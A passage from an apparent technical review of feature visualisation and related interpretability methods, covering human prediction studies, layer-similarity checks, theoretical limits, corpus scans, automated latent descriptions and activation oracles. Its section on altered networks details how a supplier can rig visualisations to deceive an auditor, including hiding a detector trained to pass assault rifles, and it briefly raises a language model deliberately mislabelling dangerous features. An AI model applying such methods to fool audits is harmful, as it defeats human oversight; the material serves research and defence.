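Repeating the search shows how much of a result is due to chance. Thompson and colleagues' runs on a single neuron reached very different activations, so one run could easily have missed what the neuron responds to most. If one run in four finds the strongest response, the chance that every run misses it is about 24 per cent with five runs (0.75⁵) and about 6 per cent with ten. Runs that end with a low activation are failed searches, and it makes sense to set them aside before looking for what the others have in common.

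The remaining results may agree only because they share a prior or a generator, so the next step is to compare them with real inputs. The activation ratio compares how strongly constructed and real inputs activate the unit, but their content matters too. If the constructed image shows fur and the dataset examples show wheels, one can collect photographs of fur and measure how strongly they activate the unit. If the activations are high, the unit probably responds to both fur and wheels, but if they are low, something else in the constructed image must be activating it.

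Real inputs with moderate activations are also worth including. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, mention the concern that an image made to maximise a unit's activation leaves out features that produce, say, 70 per cent of the maximum. If a unit's activation is 10 for fur and 7 for carpets, every search may produce an image of fur and none of carpets.

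### Predicting new activations

Someone who knows what a unit detects should be able to predict its response to a new input. Borowski and colleagues tested this on channels of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or constructed with Olah and colleagues' method.

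Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with constructed images and 92 per cent with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster.

Another experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, participants were right about 65 per cent of the time when it was constructed and 73 per cent when it was a photograph. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, the figures rose to 72 and 91 per cent. People familiar with such networks did no better than others. Channels picked for being easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones, so the results don't depend on an unlucky choice of units.

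The new photographs came from opposite extremes of each channel's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible. Photographs may also have had an advantage as references because the participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable, but a correct answer doesn't show what the participant understood. If the references and the correct answer all show dogs, a participant can match the scenes without knowing whether the channel responds to fur, ears or grass.

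*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a task in which matching scenes doesn't help. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different part. One square covered the position that lowered the channel's activation most, and the other covered the position that lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The study had 323 online participants, with 50 in each of the five main groups, and the two lead authors also took the test as experts.

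| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | Choosing between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Constructed | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

One of the other two groups saw a mixture of constructed images and photographs, and the other saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Both did about as well as the groups with constructed images or ordinary photographs. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest.

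The constructed images therefore helped only a little. A rule that ignores the channel and always picks the copy whose covered area had less contrast was right 63 per cent of the time. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the small benefit, because the two experts did only slightly better than the online participants.

The results varied widely between channels, and participants tended to do better when the effects of the two squares differed more. A square of fixed size may also not cover exactly the part that matters. Both studies tested only Olah and colleagues' method. In later versions of the covering task, people did better with images from MACO and VITAL.

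A small version of this test needs a control group without constructed inputs, because people can do better than chance without them. Zimmermann and colleagues' control group was right 60 per cent of the time without any references. Someone with that accuracy would get at least 15 out of 20 choices right about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for someone tossing a coin.

### Following the input through the network

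A constructed image can activate the right output without activating the same intermediate units as real images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the activations from both kinds of image at every layer of InceptionV1. They reasoned that photographs of cats share features such as paws, so a good constructed image of a cat should activate many of the same units as the photographs.

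They used the network's class outputs, because nobody disputes what those are supposed to detect. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations of two images, and averaged it over three kinds of pair: photographs of the same class (r_same), photographs of different classes (r_different), and a photograph with a constructed image for its class (r_constructed). They then rescaled the result:

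similarity = (r_constructed − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

If the three averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.34, the similarity is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. A value of 1 means the constructed image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other, and 0 means it is no more similar to them than an unrelated photograph is.

Geirhos and colleagues tested ten random classes with ten constructed images each. The similarity stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, then rose. The low values extended to layers that Olah and colleagues had described as detecting parts of objects. Differences confined to the early layers would matter little, because those layers detect edges and textures. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how a network processes natural images.

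This conclusion is a little too strong, because photographs of aeroplanes also share blue skies and runways. An image that showed only wings would therefore score below 1 even if the output depended only on wings. But the wings should still raise the score well above 0, so the near-zero values in the middle layers are a real reason for doubt. The main result covers one network and one method of construction.

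Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. It is also less informative about methods that aim for realistic activations. VITAL, for example, matches the activations of real images in several layers, so its images should score well in those layers whether or not they explain the unit.

### Networks altered to show false images

Some researchers have proposed using feature visualisation to audit models. An auditor, such as a regulator, would construct images for the units of a company's network and look for signs of unwanted behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues showed that the company could decide in advance which images the auditor sees.

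Suppose a unit F responds to feathers and a unit D responds to doughnuts. The company adds a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from a feature visualisation search. It then replaces F with a new unit:

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a very large number, such as 1,000. For a photograph of a feather with D = 2 and F = 30, E is 1. The first term is 0 and the second is 30, so A responds exactly as F does. During a search, E is 0. If D = 5 and F = 1, the first term is 5 and the second is 0. The gradient then comes only from D, and the search produces a doughnut.

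The classifier can easily tell search images from photographs, because a search starts from noise and its images never look much like photographs. It was right 99.5 per cent of the time on new images. Geirhos and colleagues added a circuit containing such a classifier to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, so that visualising each unit produced another unit's image. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the visualisations produce the Mona Lisa instead.

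Another of their methods needs no classifier. It adds an extra term to each unit,

new activation = y + max(0, s + b),

where y is the original activation and s comes from a filter that combines the original one with a pattern of the attacker's choice. If no photograph raises s above 10, setting b to −10 keeps the extra term at 0 for all of them. A search usually drives activations far beyond those of photographs. Once s reaches 50, the term adds 40 and pulls the search towards the chosen pattern. In one layer of the network ResNet-50, all 512 units then produced nearly the same image, and the accuracy did not change at all.

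An auditor who inspects the network's structure could notice these additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, get around this by changing only the weights. The attacker has to know roughly where searches start. Further training then reshapes the unit's activation in a "tunnel" of artificial inputs between those starting points and a target image t, so that the gradient at any input q in the tunnel is

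gradient = γ × (t − q).

With a step size of η, each step closes a fraction ηγ of the remaining distance. If ηγ is 0.1, about half a per cent of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations for real images close to their original values.

Bareeva and colleagues applied this to the "wolf spider" output of ResNet-50, with a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball as the target. The constructed images showed the dog's eyes and spots and the green of the ball, but not the layout of the photograph. In one version, the network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 per cent, and it still detected wolf spiders as well as before. Putting much more weight on the manipulation ruined the network without making the images look more like the target. Small networks had less spare capacity for the false image. The smallest of 16 networks lost about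 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the four widest lost between 2 and 5.

They also applied the attack to a weapon detector that had learned from deliberately wrong labels to classify assault rifles as harmless. Before the attack, the constructed image for the direction that represents rifles clearly showed a rifle, which could have led an auditor to the fault. Afterwards it showed a penguin, although the detector still misclassified every rifle.

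Repeating the search doesn't expose this attack, because the attacker has prepared the whole region where searches begin. Over 100 runs on the rifle direction, the similarity to the penguin photograph barely varied. Bareeva and colleagues propose comparing the result with real examples, which works better. The nine test images that most activated each unit were largely of the same kind before and after the attack. Among the top 100, about 91 were unchanged for rifles and about 72 for wolf spiders. No penguin appeared in the rifle direction's top 100. However, the image that most activated the spider unit after the attack was a Dalmatian, so an auditor should look at more than one image.

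An auditor normally sees only the altered network, so the warning sign is a mismatch between the constructed image and the real examples. An unaltered unit with several meanings can produce the same mismatch. The comparison also needs suitable test images, and an attacker can target the real examples too. Geirhos and colleagues cite Nanfack and colleagues (2024), who changed a unit's top real examples without changing its constructed images. An attack that changed both might escape detection.

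All these attacks require control of the network, and most people who visualise units have no reason to suspect tampering. The comparison of layers in InceptionV1 is more relevant to researchers studying a network they trained themselves, because nobody had altered InceptionV1. The attacks matter most when a model's supplier benefits from hiding something about it.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

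A maximum can mislead even if nobody has altered the network and the search is perfect. Suppose two units receive two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and compute

f = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − b)

g = 0.1a + 0.9(1 − b).

The functions f and g both reach their highest value, 1, at (1, 0) and their lowest, 0, at (0, 1). Feature visualisation therefore gives the same result for both, even though f is 0.9 and g is 0.1 at (1, 1).

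Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume that the activation and every number in the input lie between 0 and 1. The user receives the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations, and may use any rule to predict the activation for other inputs. Always guessing the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the difference between them. For any other rule and any unit, there is a unit of the same general kind, with the same highest and lowest points, for which the rule is wrong by at least that much on some input. No rule can therefore guarantee a smaller error than guessing the midpoint.

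A second theorem covers an easier question, whether the activation for a new input is closer to the highest value or the lowest. The answer depends on what the user already knows about the unit:

| What the user knows about the unit | Can they reliably predict its activation? | Can they reliably tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network, even a trained one | No | No |
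| It is made of straight pieces, is monotonic or is convex | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several numbers plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one number plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Two points are enough to determine a weighted sum of one number, because its graph is a straight line. For other functions, a limit on how fast the activation can change helps near the extremes. If the activation ranges from 0 to 1 and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, every input less than one unit from the peak has an activation above 0.5. Image classifiers rarely have a limit tight enough to be useful, because tiny changes to an image can change how they classify it.

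The result for weighted sums also depends on which inputs are permitted. If each number can range from 0 to 1, the best input has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative, so it shows only which weights are positive. If all inputs must have the same length, the best input is a scaled copy of the weights, as in the simplest example of feature visualisation. Someone who knows that the unit is a weighted sum can then work it out completely. This is little help with deeper units, which are not weighted sums of the input.

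The theorems are about guarantees, so they don't contradict the finding that people predicted activations with 82 per cent accuracy. Real units may tend to behave as people expect. Geirhos and colleagues consider it an open question whether training favours such units, and found only slight evidence about which units are easier for people to interpret. Among 84 units, those whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search tended to be easier, with a correlation of −0.36. The straightness of the whole search path showed no relationship with ease of interpretation.

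More varied examples reduce the problem. In the example above, measuring the activation at (1, 1) distinguishes f from g. If a unit is known to be a weighted sum of n numbers plus a constant, n + 1 well-chosen inputs determine it. No fixed number of examples is enough for an arbitrary function. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share the same five or ten highest points and still behave differently elsewhere, so examples with low and middling activations are more useful than further maxima. Borowski and colleagues' participants did better when they also saw images that activated the channel very little.

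In their poster for the work, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. They also advise combining it with other methods, including real examples.

### Inputs that people cannot judge by eye

A person can see at a glance whether five generated images show the same thing, but comparing other kinds of input requires a rule. Two different strings can describe the same molecule, so one should compare the molecules, not the strings. A DNA motif can appear at any position and on either strand, where GATA reads as TATC, so a program has to align the sequences before looking for shared patterns. In text, a program can count recurring tokens, and in a table, it can check which columns change in the same direction.

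Comparing results with real inputs is often easier outside images, because databases can replace human judgement. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, checked their constructed sequences against known motifs. A match shows that the pattern exists in nature, but not that the unit responds to it.

The prediction test carries over best when the explanation is a rule that a program can apply. To test a candidate DNA motif, researchers can insert it into real sequences and also insert its letters in scrambled order at the same positions. If the original order activates the unit in 700 of 1,000 sequences and the scrambled order does so in 650, the unit mostly responds to the mixture of letters. If the scrambled order works in only 20, the order matters. The scrambled version serves as a control, like the group without references in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment. Wang and Shen ran a similar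 test for graphs when they correctly predicted that certain wrong shapes would fool a classifier.

A rule can predict activations well without being easy to understand, so someone still has to listen to the constructed sound or read the constructed text. Metamers show that a network can recognise a word where people hear only noise. The people who rated constructed prompts could also see other information about each latent. A better test for both sound and text is to give people only the constructed inputs and ask them to predict activations for new recordings or passages.

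Comparing layers requires only activations, not human judgement. If the unit lies inside the network, the comparison needs a substitute for classes. One option is to treat the unit's top real examples as one class and random inputs as the other. For text, the activations should come from comparable positions, such as the token at which the unit responds most strongly. A constructed text that scores near 0 may still reveal something about the unit, but it is poor evidence of how the model processes ordinary sentences.

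Bareeva and colleagues tested their attack only on images. The attack relies on a search that moves gradually towards a target, so it may not transfer directly to methods that jump between tokens. Geirhos and colleagues' circuit could be easier to adapt, since it needs only a classifier to tell constructed inputs from real ones. The classifier would easily detect jumbled text from a search without a fluency penalty, but fluent text would be harder to detect.

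The theorems apply to someone who knows only the extremes, so they can be avoided when the set of inputs is small enough to test in full. For example, a scan that tries every token at one position in a fixed sentence measures all the unit's responses for that position, so none have to be predicted.

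## Choosing between construction and a search of real examples

To study a model's units, a researcher can construct an input for each unit or scan a corpus for real inputs that activate it. A scan needs only a corpus and the computing time to run the model over it. It doesn't need a searchable input space, because the corpus supplies all the candidates. One pass over the corpus can also cover every unit, whereas construction has to be repeated for each one.

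### What each approach costs

Cardoso and colleagues report that a run takes about 80 seconds on one A40 graphics processor under ideal conditions. Thompson and colleagues report about 200 seconds for EPO on an RTX A6000. The table shows these times multiplied by the number of units. Cardoso and colleagues used an SAE size of 16,384 latents and a model with 26 layers.

| Units | ADAPT, 80 seconds each | EPO, 200 seconds each |
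|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 seconds | 200 seconds |
| 486 (the latents in the ADAPT study) | 11 hours | 27 hours |
| 16,384 (one SAE) | 364 hours | 910 hours |
| 425,984 (one SAE per layer) | 394 days | 986 days |

The two columns don't show that ADAPT is the faster method, because Thompson and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model, Cardoso and colleagues used one with about 2 billion, and the hardware also differed.

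Construction takes 80 seconds per unit, so if a scan takes C seconds, construction is faster for fewer than C/80 units. Suppose a computer runs the model over 10,000 tokens per second, a speed invented for this example. A scan of 100 million tokens then takes 10,000 seconds, and the threshold is 125 units. For 500 million tokens, it is 625. Repeating construction five times per unit, to reduce the role of chance, lowers these thresholds to 25 and 125.

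Searching real examples takes almost no work for many SAE latents, because Neuronpedia already publishes the results of a scan. But a scan covers only the units chosen before it starts, so examining a new direction later requires either repeating the scan or having stored the activations. Thompson and colleagues' model has 5,120 numbers per token in its residual stream, so storing one layer for 500 million tokens would take about 5 terabytes at two bytes per number.

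Combinations of units are even harder to study by scanning real examples. One SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, too many to keep a list of top examples for each. Cardoso and colleagues consider scans for circuits and collections of latents impractical because of the compute they require. Constructing a text for one chosen pair still takes a single search.

### What a scan misses

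A scan can miss a rare trigger because the corpus is too small. If a misspelling such as "exmaple" occurs on average once in 100 million tokens, a scan of 10 million tokens has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. With 500 million tokens, the chance is over 99 per cent, but the misspelling may still not reach the list of top examples. Thompson and colleagues kept the 64 strongest passages for their "example" neuron. If thousands of passages with the correct spelling activate a neuron more strongly than the misspelling does, a list of that length will leave the misspelling out.

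Some combinations, such as "i.e. for example", are so unusual that even a very large corpus may not contain them. A corpus may also fail to separate two features. If all its French passages are about law, the top examples can't show whether a unit responds to French or to law. A constructed text might separate the two, but so would a French recipe and an English contract. Once someone has noticed the problem, writing a few such test passages is often the easiest remedy.

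Causal evidence comes from changing part of an input and measuring the activation again, which works equally well with real and constructed inputs. Cardoso and colleagues also argue that construction gives causal evidence because it produces inputs that cause the activation, but real passages cause the activations they produce too. They cite work by Méloux and colleagues, who found that correlational methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, but a search could also find strongly activating inputs for a random network.

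For ordinary inputs, real examples are plausible from the start. In one of the studies described earlier, they also helped people predict an image network's responses better than constructed images did.

### When the corpus changes the apparent meaning

Even when a unit's top examples all fit one concept, the unit may also respond to others. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same neuron can seem to represent different concepts in different corpora. Its activations within one corpus may suggest a single simple concept when it responds to something much more complex.

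They traced the illusion partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one corpus and partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. A small example shows how a narrow corpus can mislead. Suppose a unit computes

f = a + b,

where a measures how much a sentence is about quantities and b how much it is about dates. In a collection of recipes, a ranges from 0 to 5 and b is always 0, so the top examples all contain quantities. In a collection of court reports, a is always 0 and b ranges from 0 to 8, so they all contain dates. Each list looks consistent, but neither predicts how the unit responds to the other collection.

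It is better to scan several corpora and keep a separate list for each than to merge the collections, because the court reports reach 8 and push every recipe off a merged list. Using directions instead of neurons doesn't avoid the problem, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for linear combinations of activations.

### Descriptions written from top examples

Nobody can read the top examples for hundreds of thousands of latents, so researchers have a language model do it. The model receives the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description, such as "legal clauses". A second model can then use the description to predict the latent's activation at each token of other passages. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description scores.

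He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, tested such descriptions by having a language model write new text from them and checking whether the text activated the latent. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default descriptions, written by GPT-4o-mini, scored 21 out of 100. Descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40, so using a better model to write them helps, but even these often failed to produce text that activated the latent.

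One default description mentioned "coding syntax and elements related to web development". A text about a web page button, written from that description, produced an activation of 0. The latent seems to respond much more narrowly, to the programming language Dart. The description was plausible and covered the right general subject, so someone who only read it would probably not have noticed the error.

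*SAGE* (2025) identifies two common faults in descriptions written in a single pass: nobody checks them against the unit, and they miss some of the patterns when a unit responds to several. It uses an agent to propose several explanations, test them on the SAE and revise them. These tests can also correct a description that reflects the corpus more than the unit, if the agent tries texts unlike the original examples.

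### Searching for a label

The gradient search for a label, described earlier, relies on a language model to judge which tokens a candidate label fits. In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, a 2025 workshop paper, Schulz and Fallows minimise

prediction error + λ₁ × entropy of the mixture + λ₂ × unnaturalness of the label.

The entropy is 0 for a single token and about 0.69 for an even mixture of two, so the second term pushes the search towards one readable token. The third term penalises tokens that the language model gives a low probability at that position.

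The search found suitable labels for four artificial features: "animal", "mamm" for mammals, "number", and, for a feature that marked Chinese text, the Chinese word for "Chinese". It failed on palindromes, returning "a", because the language model could not recognise palindromes even when given the correct label.

The first attempt at mammals also failed, because the training text contained too few other animals. If 100 training tokens include 50 mammals, two other animals and 48 unrelated words, the label "animal" classifies 98 of them correctly, so a narrower label can improve the result by only two tokens. After more animals that weren't mammals were added, the search produced "mamm".

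These results are modest because the activations were artificial and could only be 0 or 1, the labels were single tokens, and the settings varied from case to case. The method also needs a separate optimisation for each unit, as constructing an input does, and text with known activations, as a scan does. Schulz and Fallows suggest that it could be useful when a language model might deliberately write poor descriptions of dangerous features. It would reduce that risk but not remove it, since an untrustworthy model could also misclassify the tokens.

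### Describing a direction directly

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to describe a direction without seeing examples of what activates it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) inserted a latent's direction into a model in place of a token's embedding and trained the model to produce the latent's existing description from Neuronpedia. They tested it on 1,550 latents left out of training. A language model scored its descriptions against the existing ones, giving an average of 76 out of 100. Copying the description of the most similar training latent scored 58.5, and an untrained model scored 40.

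The main weakness is that the training descriptions come from top examples, so the model can learn the mistakes in them. A high score then means only that the model reproduces those descriptions well. The method also transferred poorly to differences between two activations, scoring 32 on a measure of how well descriptions predict activations, compared with 45 for latents.

He et al. address copied mistakes by also training on activations. Their model first learns from Neuronpedia's descriptions, then writes several descriptions for each new latent. Another language model writes texts from each description, and the training favours descriptions whose texts activate the latent strongly. The table gives the scores for text written from the finished descriptions, for the first of the two layers tested in each model.

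| Source of the description | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 21.0 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 38.9 | 54.5 | 35.3 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 58.4 | 53.6 |

SAEExplainer also scored highest in the other three layers, though it scored only 26.6 in one layer of Gemma 2 27B. The test favours it because its training rewards almost the same thing the test measures.

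For the latent that responds to Dart, a text written from SAEExplainer's description reached an activation of 135.5, about 1.7 times the highest activation listed for the latent (80.6). A good description can therefore lead to an input that strongly activates a latent, without any search over tokens.

### Describing what a model represents at one moment

Other methods describe the activations that a particular text produces. These activations show what the model represents at that moment, but not which other inputs would activate a given unit, which is what feature visualisation is used to find out.

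Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Their best oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the models' internals. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on an H100 processor, after which it can answer any number of questions.

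The oracles often guess wrong, and their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of their free-text answers in one evaluation were too generic to check, and that an oracle's stated confidence gives almost no information about whether it is right.

A correct answer can also mislead, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the input text already revealed. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this using a model that had learned facts about invented people in training, and gave the model only a person's name. Oracles for openly available models answered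 about 14 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent without oracle training. Oracles can therefore extract some information that isn't in the text, but not reliably.

A natural language autoencoder checks whether a description preserves the information in an activation. One model describes the activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the English text replaces an SAE's list of latents, so nobody has to label latents afterwards.

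Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B about a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of 32 ways of phrasing the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The descriptions therefore made available information that the model did not report when asked directly.

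However, these descriptions often contain false claims, and producing one for every token of a long transcript takes too much computation. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims with extra training that rewarded accurate statements. They also averaged activations over windows of up to 256 tokens, which reduces the number of descriptions needed but can dilute information that appears at only a few tokens. With longer training, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's historical period even as the reconstructions continued to improve.

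### Which approach to use

The table applies when you have access to the model's activations. Construction with gradients also requires the model's weights. Whichever method produces the first explanation, the next step is to test it by predicting the unit's activation on new inputs and then measuring the activation.

| Input | Number of units | Available data | Purpose | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
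| Text | A few | Any | Find the strongest or most unusual triggers | Several runs of ADAPT or GCG; EPO if fluency matters |
| Text | Thousands | Several large corpora | Catalogue what the units detect | One scan per corpus and automated descriptions; construct texts where a description fails |
| Text | Thousands | Existing descriptions of similar latents | Describe new latents | A model trained to describe directions |
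| Text | One activation at a time | The text being studied | See what the model represents at that moment | An activation oracle or natural language autoencoder |
| Images | Any number | Many photographs | Predict responses to ordinary images | A scan; construct images to separate features that occur together |
| Images | A few | No suitable photographs | Get a first idea of what a unit detects | MACO with a published average spectrum, or two different generators |
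| Sound or time series | Any number | Recordings | Identify a recognisable pattern | A scan, with the strongest moments aligned |
| Tables with few columns | A few | The rules for a valid row | Find the highest possible activation | An exhaustive search or mixed-integer programming |
| Tables with many columns | Any number | Real rows | See what changes the activation in practice | A scan, then small valid changes to real rows |
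| Graphs or molecules | A few | Known examples for comparison | Find a shared substructure | A search restricted to valid structures, alongside a scan |
| DNA or proteins | A few | Natural sequences and known motifs | Find a candidate motif | Fast SeqProp, then insert the motif into natural sequences |
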